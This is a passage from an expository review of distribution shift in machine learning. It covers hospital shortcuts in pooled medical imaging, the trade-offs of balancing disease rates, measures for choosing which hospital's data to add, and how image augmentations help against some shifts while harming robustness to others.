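Unequal disease rates between hospitals give a model a shortcut, but they don't determine how much the model uses it. When MIMIC and NIH are pooled, about 94% of the cardiomegaly cases come from MIMIC, a slightly higher share than for pneumonia. Yet Compton and colleagues found that extra data almost always raised worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly, while for pneumonia it rarely raised it and often lowered it substantially.

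They suggest this is because cardiomegaly is easier to detect. Its median worst-group accuracy was 36%, compared with 16% for pneumonia. When an image shows a clear sign of the disease, knowing the hospital adds little to the prediction, but the visible evidence of pneumonia is harder to use, so the hospital is a more useful clue. This explanation fits the results, but the team did not test it directly, and they mention differences in labelling as another possibility. In the study by Zech and colleagues, for example, the software that labelled Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist's report raised it as a possibility, which was a more liberal rule than the one used at the other two sites. Pooling labels made under different rules introduces some concept shift in addition to the hospital shortcut.

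Both medians are also very low. A typical pneumonia model misclassified 84% of its worst group, so the experiment mostly compares poor classifiers with each other. A different threshold might have changed some of the comparisons.

### Balancing the disease rates

If unequal disease rates create the shortcut, an obvious remedy is to equalize them. Compton and colleagues kept all the data from the hospital with the higher rate and discarded healthy patients from the other until the rates matched. For pneumonia in MIMIC and NIH, that means discarding about 91,000 of the 113,000 NIH images.

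Pooling had harmed 47 settings. Balancing improved on the unbalanced pool in 45 of them, but the balanced pool beat the base hospital alone in only 33. In the other 14, the team would have done better to leave the second hospital out. Balancing also lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 settings that pooling had helped.

With balancing, adding a second hospital did harm in 21 of the 108 settings, compared with 47 without balancing. The improvement was largest for NIH, where the share of harmful additions fell from 59% to 22%. For CheXpert it fell only from 37% to 30%.

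Much of the damage from balancing probably comes from discarding images. When the team held the size of the training set fixed, balancing did worse than not balancing in 16% of settings, down from 27%. Balancing helped most where the two hospitals' disease rates differed most, which is also where the shortcut is strongest. However, discarding healthy patients also raises the overall disease rate in the training data, so some of the gain may come from models diagnosing disease more often.

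### Why balancing can fail in theory

Balancing has another problem besides lost data. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* that a model can still depend on a nuisance, such as the scanner, after balancing has removed its link with the label. This happens when features of the image mix information about the nuisance and the label.

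One of their examples has a label y, a nuisance z and two measurements:

$$x_1 = y - z + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = y + z + \text{noise}$$

Think of y as the severity of a disease and z as the brightness that a hospital's scanner adds. In balanced data, y and z are unrelated. With the paper's variances (1 for y, 0.5 for z, 1.5 for the noise in x₁ and 0.5 for the noise in x₂), the best prediction of y is roughly 0.26x₁ + 0.43x₂. It puts more weight on x₂ because x₂ is less noisy. Substituting the definitions gives

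$$0.70y + 0.17z + \text{noise}$$

so the prediction still rises with z. On balanced data this is the right choice, and its mean squared error is 0.30, whereas always guessing the average would give 1. Suppose the model then moves to a hospital where brightness falls as severity rises. If z is about −2y there, the error is 0.64. If z is about −4y, it is 1.21, which is worse than ignoring the image.

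The sum x₁ + x₂ avoids this because z cancels out. Predicting y as a third of that sum gives an error of 0.33 at every hospital, regardless of how z relates to y. Balancing alone won't lead a model to this rule, because the other rule does slightly better on the balanced data.

If a model could also determine z exactly from the image, it could subtract z from both measurements and the problem would disappear. So, oddly, balancing should be most reliable when the hospital is easiest to recognize. In support of this, Compton and colleagues report that balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), and that the hospital could be identified from the atelectasis models' embeddings with 93% accuracy rather than about 99%. But this is only one disease, and balancing may have failed there for other reasons.

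Puli and colleagues proposed NuRD, which adds a second step to balancing. It first reweights the data to make the label and the nuisance independent, then trains a representation to be informative about the label, with a penalty for any remaining dependence on the nuisance. They trained it on a pool in which 90% of the pneumonia cases came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy patients came from CheXpert, and reversed the proportions in the test data. They used the border of each image, which lies outside the lungs, as the nuisance. Ordinary training gave 89% accuracy on data like the training set and 37% on the reversed test, where guessing would give 50%. NuRD lowered the first figure to 75% and raised the second to 61%. The images were only 32×32 pixels, and few real pools have such a strong link between hospital and diagnosis.

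### Other scans and more recent remedies

Compton and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only chest X-rays, pairs of hospitals and one disease at a time. They didn't try a larger network, or reweighting images instead of discarding them. They also decided when to stop training using an F1 score that ignored which hospital each image came from, although a developer with that information could have used worst-group accuracy. Later papers have covered other kinds of medical data. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), for example, looks at predicting deaths in intensive care.

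The clearest confirmation comes from breast screening. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with 5,997 screening cases from a Canadian province, only 149 of them suspicious. To make up for the shortage, they added abnormal cases, but no healthy ones, from two outside collections. AUC on the Canadian test set fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644, and adding both collections did more harm than adding one.

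Every outside image in the training data was abnormal, which makes this the most extreme form of the pneumonia problem. Even after identical preprocessing, a classifier could identify an image's source almost perfectly. The team attributes the drop in performance to domain shift, meaning differences in scanners and in how the collections were assembled. But they never added healthy outside patients as a comparison, so their design can't separate domain shift from the shortcut of predicting abnormality from an image's source. They also trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen network, which may have limited the model's ability to adapt to the mixture.

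When disease rates differ less between sources, pooling may simply not help, rather than do harm. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, used three small collections of eye photographs with glaucoma rates from 26% to 56%. Networks trained on one collection had an average AUC of 0.913 on new images from it and 0.702 on the other two. Training on two collections and testing on the third gave 0.695. Adjusting the colours of every image to match a reference raised the single-source result from 0.702 to 0.755, and stronger colour augmentation did about as well. Unlike Compton and colleagues, they tested on a collection outside the pool, so their result concerns new hospitals rather than the ones that supplied the data.

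Research on speech recordings gives some support for balancing. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026) compares depression detectors' scores on pooled collections with their scores on a collection left out of training. For one set of speech features, the AUC was 0.206 higher on the pooled collections. Equalizing the depression rates cut that gap to 0.023, while merely shrinking the data to the same size hardly changed it. Balancing mainly corrected an inflated score, which is useful but doesn't mean the detectors got better at recognizing depression. Adding data for an under-represented group doesn't reliably help either. In X-rays and skin images, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found no consistent link between how under-represented a subgroup had been and how much it gained from a larger share of the fine-tuning data.

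Another option is to use the second hospital's images without its labels. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) pretrained a network on unlabelled X-rays from two sites, then froze it and trained a pneumonia classifier on labelled images from one site. This keeps differences in disease rates between sites out of the classifier's training labels. The pretraining raised AUC on an unseen site by about 0.095. *HarMoE* (2026) keeps the labels but gives the network components that specialize in particular X-ray collections, and reports consistent gains on outside data.

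Trying to remove the hospital signal altogether has had mixed results. When the self-supervised study also trained its network to make the sites harder to tell apart, the network's features contained less information about the site, but AUC improved under some shifts and not others.

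## Intensive-care records: choosing which hospital's data to add

A developer who needs more patients than one hospital can supply can often choose among several others, but may have to do so before any of them shares its full records. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen tested whether an easily computed measure of the distance between hospitals' data can guide the choice. They used eICU, a public database of about 200,000 intensive-care stays at 208 US hospitals. From each of the 12 largest hospitals, they took 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. The task was 24-hour mortality prediction, a benchmark in which a model uses a patient's intensive-care records to predict whether the patient will die.

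The team trained three types of model: logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs; LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. Each result is an average over 25 runs with different splits of the data. The test patients all came from a single hospital, the target, unlike in the X-ray study by Compton and colleagues.

### One extra hospital

AUC again measures performance, here how reliably a model ranks patients who died above survivors. Replacing a hospital's training data with another hospital's usually lowered AUC. With data from hospital 199 in place of their own, models for hospital 338 lost 0.04, but models for hospital 73 gained 0.06. Only 1.9% of patients at hospital 73 died, compared with 5–10% elsewhere, so its 1,500 training patients include about 28 deaths. Hospital 199's data may have helped simply because it included more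 deaths.

Adding a hospital's data, rather than substituting it, also had mixed effects. With logistic regression, adding data from hospital 443 raised AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. A typical test set of 400 patients contains only 20 to 40 deaths, so the 0.01 drop could easily be due to chance.

Across all pairs of hospitals, data that worked badly as a replacement also tended to work badly as an addition (correlation 0.47). The effects of replacement were also correlated across model types (0.76 between LightGBM and logistic regression, and 0.47 between LightGBM and the LSTM), which suggests that much of the effect comes from the data rather than the training method.

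### Measuring distance with a classifier

To compare two hospitals, the team trained a logistic classifier to tell their patients apart. Its output s(x) is the estimated probability that a patient with records x came from the candidate hospital rather than the target hospital. The paper's measure of distance between the hospitals, the Score, is the average of s(x) over the candidate hospital's patients. If the two hospitals' patients are indistinguishable, s(x) is about 0.5 for every patient, so the Score is also about 0.5. If the classifier separates them perfectly, the Score is close to 1.

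The same classifier also yields a KL divergence. Write P for the candidate's distribution and Q for the target's. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital,

$$\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}$$

so a patient with s(x) = 0.8 is of a kind four times as common at the candidate hospital as at the target. Averaging the logarithm of this density ratio over the candidate's patients gives KL(P‖Q).

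Suppose 80% of the candidate's patients and 20% of the target's are recovering from surgery, and nothing else distinguishes them. Then s(x) is 0.8 for surgical patients and 0.2 for the rest. The Score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the KL divergence is 0.8 log 4 − 0.2 log 4, or about 0.83. (The ratio can also serve as a weight on each individual patient, which is the idea behind importance weighting.)

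This method avoids estimating P and Q separately, which is impractical for records with so many variables. But the log ratio grows without limit as s(x) approaches 1, so the team kept s(x) between 0.01 and 0.99.

Across all pairs of hospitals, the Score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC from replacing the target's data with the candidate's. That was the strongest correlation of any measure the team tried, but the Score still accounts for only about 9% of the variation. The reported p-value of 0.0005 probably overstates the evidence, because it was calculated as if the 132 pairs were independent, although they all involve the same 12 hospitals.

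Demographic statistics were worse predictors of the loss of AUC. The hospitals differed greatly (the share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53%), but differences in age, sex, race or death rates did not significantly predict the loss. Race came closest, at p = 0.05.

Including the outcome among the classifier's inputs made almost no difference to the correlation (−0.300 instead of −0.301). This is only weak evidence against concept shift, meaning differences between hospitals in how patients' records relate to death, because a logistic classifier gives the outcome a single weight. It can detect that deaths are more common at one hospital among otherwise similar patients, but not that the same blood pressure is more dangerous there.

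The Score does have the advantage of needing few records. Scores computed from 50 patients correlated at 0.955 with Scores computed from 2,000, so a hospital could share a small sample for comparison before anyone negotiates access to the rest.

### Adding the closest or the farthest three

The team added the three hospitals with the lowest Scores instead of trying all 165 ways to choose three from 11 candidates. It compared the result with adding the three with the highest Scores, or a random sample of the same size from all the remaining hospitals. The table shows the logistic regression results for hospital 199.

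| Training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 alone | 0.842 |
| With the three closest hospitals | 0.855 |
| With a random mixture of hospitals | 0.842 |
| With the three farthest hospitals | 0.826 |

(The paper's text says "worst three" for both 0.855 and 0.826. It also states that the closest three did best, so the higher figure must be theirs.)

The extra data helped, made no difference or did harm, depending on which hospital it came from. The differences are small given how few deaths the test sets contain. Still, adding data from the three closest hospitals also worked best for hospital 443, where the gap in results between the closest and farthest hospitals remained when the team limited each hospital to 1,200 or 1,000 patients.

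It is less clear that closeness was the reason. Hospitals 167, 300 and 458 were the three closest to both targets, while hospitals 73 and 252 were among the three farthest from both. The Score may therefore have separated generally useful hospitals from generally poor ones. Hospital 73, with about 28 deaths, would be a weak source of training data for almost any target. Testing targets with different nearest neighbours would help settle this.

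Two results also went against the rule of adding the closest hospitals and avoiding the farthest. At hospital 443, the LSTM improved slightly even with data from the farthest three, which the team links to the common belief that deep networks benefit more from extra data. At hospital 199, adding data from the closest three raised AUC but lowered worst-group accuracy across racial groups from 0.750 to 0.500, whereas at hospital 443 adding the closest three raised worst-group accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833. The team thinks the fall at hospital 199 is probably due to small samples. This is plausible, because in a group of four patients a single extra error would lower accuracy from 0.750 to 0.500. But with samples that small, the experiment can't show whether choosing by distance is safe for minority patients.

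### The starting point matters

The paper's appendix repeats the exercise with US census data to predict income level in South Dakota. The team first trained on up to 4,000 South Dakotans and then added 12,000 Californians. Accuracy on South Dakotans fell by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for four of the five model types. The fifth, a tree-based method called XGBoost, showed no significant fall.

The team then built the same final mixture by keeping the training set at 25% South Dakotans and 75% Californians as it grew from 4,000 to 16,000 people. This time, accuracy rose for every model. Whether the added data seems to hurt therefore depends on whether all of the first 4,000 people come from South Dakota or only 1,000 of them do.

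Geography was a poor guide to which state's data to add. Data from Louisiana alone helped about as much as data from a mixture of states near South Dakota, such as Nebraska and Iowa. South Dakota's own data from later years was only slightly better. For all five types of model, the change in accuracy from adding a state's data was significantly related to the estimated increase in KL divergence.

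### The Data Usefulness Coefficient

The Score ranks candidates by distance alone, ignoring how many records each offers and whether they duplicate what other sources already supply. *Predicting data value before collection* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2025) proposes a measure that accounts for both, the Data Usefulness Coefficient (DUC). It predicts what share of a model's excess risk a new source would remove. Excess risk is how far the model's average loss on the target exceeds the lowest loss a model of its kind could achieve. A DUC of 0.2 means the new source should remove a fifth of the excess risk. The calculation requires only the averages of the input variables, so a developer can do it before paying to collect outcomes.

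This is possible under an assumption about how sources differ, called random shift. Suppose all combinations of inputs and outcomes are divided into many small regions that are equally likely in some underlying population. In each source, the probability of a region is its underlying probability multiplied by a random weight, which has a mean of 1 and is drawn independently for each region. Sources therefore differ in many small, unrelated ways. For example, one might have slightly more elderly smokers with high cholesterol and slightly fewer young athletes with low cholesterol.

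Each region covers both inputs and outcomes, so the same weights change both P(x) and P(y|x). If a source's input averages have shifted a lot, the relation between its inputs and outcomes has probably shifted too. Under pure covariate shift, however, P(y|x) is the same everywhere, so the input averages give no information about it.

The formula is easiest to read when the target distribution is fixed and the sources' shifts are independent. Each source k then has an effective size

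$$e_k = \frac{1}{v_k + 1/n_k}$$

where n_k is its number of records and v_k measures how far it has shifted (the variance of its weights divided by the number of regions). For target data v is zero, so the effective size is simply the number of records. The DUC of a new source is its share of the total:

$$\mathrm{DUC} = \frac{e_{\text{new}}}{e_1 + \dots + e_K + e_{\text{new}}}$$

A shifted source is worth at most 1/v_k target examples, however large the source gets. In the blood-test example, Δ²/σ² took the place of v_k in this limit.

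Zhang and Rothenhäusler give the example of a developer with 50 target records and 1,000 records from a shifted source with v = 0.1. Those 1,000 records have an effective size of 9.90. Adding 100 target records would remove about 62.5% of the excess risk. Adding 200 records from the shifted source would raise its effective size only to 9.92 and remove about 0.03% of the excess risk.

When the sources' shifts are related, the DUC becomes a squared partial correlation, which the developer can estimate as follows. Suppose the target is California and the developer has surveyed 30 Californians. By chance they may be younger or better educated than Californians in general, whose true averages are available from the census. For each input variable, the developer calculates two gaps:

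- the average for all Californians minus the average in the sample of 30
- the average in the candidate state minus the average in the sample of 30

The developer first rescales the variables to have equal variance and be uncorrelated. The estimated DUC is then the squared correlation between the two lists of gaps, after removing what the other sources in the training set already explain. Geometrically, this is a projection that measures how much of the sample's remaining error lies in the direction in which the candidate would move it.

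The precision of the estimate depends on the number of input variables, because each variable contributes one pair of gaps. With 30 variables and a true DUC of 0.25, the standard large-sample formula for a squared correlation gives a standard error of about 0.14, so candidates with similar coefficients would be hard to rank.

### How well the coefficient ranks sources

Zhang and Rothenhäusler tested the coefficient on California incomes, using 30 Californians and 1,000 people from one of ten other states. Averaged over 1,000 trials, the DUC matched the true ranking of the states better than KL divergence or the classifier score from *The Data Addition Dilemma*. But all three ranked New York or New Jersey highest, so a developer who wanted only one state would have done equally well with any of the three measures. The two older measures overrated states further down the list, such as Texas.

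In a second test, the target was the cholesterol of US adults in 2017 and the candidates were health surveys from earlier years. None of the three measures ranked the best dataset first. The DUC ranked the second-best first, and the other two ranked a worse one first. In simulations, the DUC accurately predicted the size of the improvement, but the simulated data followed the random-shift assumption exactly. The income data had already passed diagnostic tests of that assumption in earlier work, so both settings favoured the method. The ranking for income also became less accurate when the team computed the DUC from a single trial instead of averaging over many subsamples.

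The assumption fails when sources differ systematically. Suppose a hospital records a death only if it happens before the patient is transferred elsewhere. Its patients could have the same average age, blood pressure and test results as the target hospital's, so comparing these averages would not reveal that some of its outcomes are wrong. Conversely, a hospital with much older patients may look too different to be useful, even though the same signs predict death there.

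The DUC also can't predict harm, because it is a squared correlation and so is never negative. The theory assumes that the developer will give each source its best weight, in which case extra data never hurts, as in the blood-test example. But a developer who simply pools the records can still end up with a worse model, as happened at hospital 199.

### Larger tables and the choice of validation data

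Results were more favourable in the October 2026 tabular study by Rubachev and colleagues, where more data usually helped even when the test data had shifted. The gains were steady but small. Roughly a thousandfold more data lowered XGBoost's typical error by about 2.5% for cooking times and 3% for delivery times.

This doesn't contradict the intensive-care results, because the two studies added different kinds of data. Rubachev and colleagues took larger samples of the same historical records, much like the census experiment in which the mixture stayed fixed and accuracy rose. The blood-test formula predicts the same result, because a pool with no target data has bias Δ at any size, and more data only reduces the variance. At hospital 199, the extra records instead diluted data from the target itself.

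When extra rows worsened performance under shift, the choice of model seems to have been the cause. The team trained 95,700 simple neural networks with between about 10,000 and 10 million parameters. Larger networks did better on ordinary tests, and their advantage grew with the amount of data, but on shifted tests networks with around 100,000 parameters were about as good as any on most tasks. A developer who tunes on ordinary validation data will therefore choose ever larger networks as the dataset grows, with little or no benefit under the shift. LightGBM was less sensitive than the neural networks to the choice of validation data.

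A developer with some target-like data must decide whether to train on it or keep it for validation. Rubachev and colleagues compared the two options after making the shift more severe, for example by predicting flight delays in 2024 from flights between March and December 2020. They gave the target-like rows as additional examples to TabPFN v3.5, a pretrained network that takes a table of labelled examples as input and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. With an ordinary neural network, they used those rows only to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

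TabPFN improved a great deal with the target-like rows, especially when it had few other rows. But adding more of the mismatched historical rows began to lower its performance under shift. The ordinary network generally held steady or improved, and it did about as well with 5,000 validation rows as with 40,000.

This is a reason to keep some target data for validation when most of the training data comes from elsewhere. A hospital could use the Score or the DUC to decide which records to request, then test whether those records help on its own held-out patients. But this test would be much noisier than in the tabular study, where the smallest validation set had more than three times as many rows as hospital 199 had training patients.

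## Image augmentation that helps against some shifts and harms others

An augmentation that protects a model against one change in its images often makes it weaker against another. This happens even though the developer chooses the alteration and the label can stay correct, since a foggy photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Augmentation also reuses images the developer already has, so it avoids the new patients, scanners and labelling habits that usually come with another hospital's data.

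### Noise, fog and spatial frequency

Gaussian noise, one of the simplest augmentations, adds a small random amount to every pixel. Earlier research had found that training with this noise and adversarial training both made image classifiers more robust to noise and many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and low contrast. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explained much of this pattern in terms of spatial frequency.

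Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness changes from one place to the next in an image. A sky that fades slowly from pale to dark blue has low spatial frequency, while fur, grain and sharp edges have high frequency. A Fourier transform splits any image into wave patterns, from broad to fine, and gives the strength of each. Photographs consist mostly of broad patterns, so random noise, which is equally strong at every frequency, disturbs the fine patterns much more in proportion. Blur removes fine detail, while fog and low contrast mainly change the broad patterns.

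The team trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 artificial corruptions at five strengths each. The table gives the accuracy for four of them. The last column is for AutoAugment, a mixture of many image operations.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
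| Shot noise (grain) | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

Training with noise raised accuracy on nine corruptions and lowered it on six. ImageNet results were similar. Accuracy on noisy images rose from 45% to 70%, while accuracy on foggy ones fell from 57% to 47%.

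Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the averaging method. It raised mean accuracy over the corruptions from 77% to 81%. But the benchmark's usual summary score divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging, and by that measure adversarial training was 8% worse than ordinary training. The ordinary network got only 10% of foggy images wrong, so the rise to 27% with adversarial training counts as nearly tripling the error.

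To test the frequency explanation directly, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to the test images, each at the same strength. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The network trained with noise and the one trained with adversarial perturbations did much better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the lowest ones. On noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two.

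Ordinary training does not discourage a network from relying on fine detail. In another experiment, networks given only the high-frequency detail of ImageNet photographs, which is almost invisible to people, identified half of them correctly. Noise makes these cues unreliable, so a network trained with it learns to depend more on broad patterns, which fog disturbs. Putting a filter that removed fine detail in front of the network produced a similar trade-off without any augmentation. Accuracy rose from 73% to 89% on images with Gaussian blur and fell from 90% to 82% on foggy ones.

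Training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption doesn't always protect against that corruption. When the team trained on low-frequency noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily but needs broad patterns, because those make up most of a photograph. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the failure to the noise destroying the normal statistics of natural images. Frequency therefore helps explain the harm from noise training, but it isn't a reliable guide to choosing a better augmentation.

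### Mixtures of augmentations

Using a wider variety of alterations worked better. AutoAugment applies a mixture of operations that an automated search selected for accuracy on unaltered images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because the test contains similar changes. AutoAugment still improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, all except pixelation, but it made the network less robust to a few individual frequencies.

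A useful mix of image operations can include some that are harmful. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) separately tested each operation in RandAugment, a similar method that picks operations at random, on six datasets. During training, they either applied the chosen operation to an image or left the image unaltered. The test images had a property missing from the training data, such as a new colour, hospital or camera location.

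No operation gave a strong improvement on every dataset. Inverting the images helped on dSprites and Shapes3D, two collections of computer-generated shapes. It harmed results on two collections of small objects (MPI3D and SmallNORB) and on iWildCam, a set of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Changing the colours helped on most datasets but harmed results on Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in stained tissue from different hospitals. The paper plots each result as a deviation from the mean for that dataset, so "harm" here means doing worse than the mean, not necessarily worse than using no augmentation.

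Wiles and colleagues conclude that an augmentation helps when it imitates real variation in the images. Otherwise, the model may waste capacity learning to ignore changes that never occur. The task also matters. On dSprites, methods differed in how well they recognized shapes in an unseen colour, but all of them were almost perfect at recognizing the colour of unseen shapes.

These results leave open whether augmentation helps with natural shifts, where Taori and colleagues had found little benefit from most robustness techniques. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reported a large benefit for one such shift. The researchers collected 30,000 drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects and used them to test networks trained on photographs.

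| Training method | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| Artistic style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

AugMix blends several versions of an image, each made with simple alterations. DeepAugment passes the image through another neural network while randomly disturbing its calculations. Both change an image's texture in many ways, as does redrawing it in an artistic style. Renditions differ from photographs largely in texture. Adding noise helped much less than these methods. Adversarial training had the smallest gap between photographs and renditions but the highest error on both, which is why Taori and colleagues also required a gain in plain accuracy.

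The same team trained networks to recognize types of business from Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The error rate roughly doubled on French shopfronts, and none of the augmentations helped much. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French buildings and shopfronts look different from North American ones, and scrambling an image's texture doesn't reproduce those differences. No method consistently improved robustness across all their tests.

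### How a correctly labelled example can do harm

Augmented examples can raise a model's *standard error*, meaning its error on ordinary, unaltered test data, even when every label is correct and the model is flexible enough to fit every example. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show this with a linear model in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*.

A simplified version of their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the model predicts

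$$\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The correct weights are (1, 0), so the label is x₁. Suppose the original training data contains no variation in either input. Every pair of weights then fits it equally well, and training produces the pair with the smallest norm (the square root of w₁² + w₂²), which is (0, 0). Similarly, many settings of a large neural network's weights fit its training data, and the training procedure determines which one the network ends up with.

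Now add one example at (1, 1) with its correct label of 1. The weights must sum to 1, and the smallest pair that does so is (0.5, 0.5). The first weight has moved closer to its correct value and the second has moved away from it. Which change matters more depends on how much each input varies in the test data. If both have a mean of zero and they are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 10, the mean squared error is

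$$1\cdot(w_1-1)^2 + 10\cdot w_2^2$$

The extra example raises the error from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. If both variances were 1, it would lower the error to 0.5. For these correct weights, the example increases the error whenever x₂ has more than three times the variance of x₁.

More examples along the same diagonal, such as (2, 2) with the label 2, wouldn't change the fit. But one example in another direction, such as (1, −1) with the label 1, would give the correct weights and remove the error. So the damage comes from adding information about some directions and not others. Raghunathan and colleagues prove more generally that extra data can't raise standard error in this kind of model if the combined data covers every direction, or if the inputs vary equally in all of them.

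They also give an example closer to real augmentation. The correct function is a staircase, and the model fits a smooth curve through a few points. With the original points alone, the curve is a straight line that follows the staircase quite well. The augmented copies lie just to the left and right of each point, on the same step, and correctly show that the function is flat there. To pass through all of these points, the curve has to bend sharply, so it ends up far from the staircase in regions with little data.

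If this is what happens in neural networks, the harm should fade as the original dataset grows. It did on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy by less when there were more labelled images. This is evidence against theories in which accuracy and robustness conflict regardless of the amount of data, at least for small perturbations that don't change what the image shows.

### How robust self-training limits the damage

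As a remedy, Raghunathan and colleagues studied robust self-training, which uses additional unlabelled images. The developer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled data and uses it to pseudo-label the unlabelled images. A second model then trains on both sets, including perturbed copies. The reasoning in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) is that the ordinary model does well on ordinary inputs, so its pseudo-labels should have low error on average, and the second model can imitate it across much more of the distribution.

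In the two-input example, the ordinary model has weights (0, 0) and predicts 0 for everything. That sounds like a useless teacher, but imitating it still helps. The second model has to fit the example at (1, 1), so its weights must sum to 1. Among the pairs that do, it chooses the one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's, which means minimizing

$$1\cdot w_1^2 + 10\cdot w_2^2$$

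Because x₂ varies more, weight on it changes the predictions more and is penalized ten times as heavily. The best choice is w₁ = 10/11 and w₂ = 1/11. Its error is 1/11, or about 0.09, compared with 2.75 for the smallest-norm fit and 1 for the ordinary model.

All pairs of weights that sum to 1 lie on a line, and the correct pair is on it. Both methods move from (0, 0) to the nearest point on that line, which always brings the weights closer to the correct ones, but they measure distance differently. The smallest-norm fit treats both directions equally, so its weights can get closer to the correct ones while its predictions get worse. Self-training measures distance by the effect on test predictions, so getting closer means a lower test error. It uses the unlabelled data only to learn how much each input varies.

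For linear models with noise-free labels and unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training provably never raises standard error above the ordinary model's. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images brought it back to 91.8%, recovering a little over half of the loss. Training on rotated and shifted images raised accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it further to 95.8%.

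### Choosing an augmentation for a known shift

A developer who knows how the images will change can often do better than with a generic mixture of augmentations. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) studied models that have to work in new places, for example on photographs from a wildlife camera in a new location. Some of the background in these photographs helps to identify the animal at other cameras too, as when savanna suggests that a large grey shape is an elephant. But a model can also learn to associate elephants with the two particular trees in front of one camera, just because that camera happened to photograph many elephants.

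A *targeted augmentation* randomizes the misleading features and keeps the useful ones. A generic augmentation, such as flipping the image, keeps both. Domain-invariant augmentation tries to randomize everything that differs between locations, including useful features such as the habitat.

The team compared the three in a linear model with D training locations and p features that vary by location. Let C be the extra error from ignoring all p features, compared with the best possible linear model. With unlimited images from each location, the expected extra error at new locations is as follows.

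- With no augmentation or a generic one, it is at least C(1 − D/p) when there are fewer locations than features.
- With domain-invariant augmentation, it is exactly C, however many locations there are.
- With targeted augmentation, it shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D once D is large enough compared with the number of useful features.

In the paper's simulations, 5 location features were useful and 500 were not. With 50 training locations, the first formula gives at least 90% of C, so an unaugmented model gains little from the location features even with unlimited images. The formula depends on the number of locations, not the number of images, which fits Friedman and Chowers' finding that more images from the same part of the range didn't improve robustness. Generic augmentation did help in simulations with few images, because it stopped the model from memorizing individual examples.

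For iWildCam, the team cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from another camera that had recorded the same species. For birdsong recordings, they pasted each call onto background sound from the same region and varied the volume. The table shows macro F1, the average of F1 over all species, on data from new cameras and microphones.

| Training data | iWildCam | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|
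| No augmentation | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Pasted onto any background | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| Pasted onto a background with a suitable habitat | 36.5% | 37.8% |

More than half of the gain came from changing the background, and the rest came from matching the new background to the bird's habitat. On birdsong from the original microphones, the two pasting methods scored 76.0% and 75.6%, so a developer using an ordinary validation set would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

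The largest improvement was on Camelyon17, the tissue slides on which Wiles and colleagues found that changing the colours did harm. Gao and colleagues also changed the colours, but reached 90.5% accuracy at new hospitals, compared with 75.3% for the best generic or domain-invariant method they tried. Their changes probably helped because they varied only the strength of the two dyes used to stain the tissue. Hospitals differ in their staining, whereas a general colour change can produce slides that no laboratory would. The two studies also differed in other ways, so comparing them isn't a controlled test.

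Targeted augmentation helps less when the starting model is stronger. A large version of CLIP fine-tuned on Camelyon17 scored 96.0% at new hospitals without targeted augmentation and 97.1% with it. On iWildCam, the score rose from 43.5% to 45.5%. Unlike generic augmentation, targeted augmentation also requires the developer to have outlines of the animals or the timing of each bird call, and to judge correctly which differences between locations matter.

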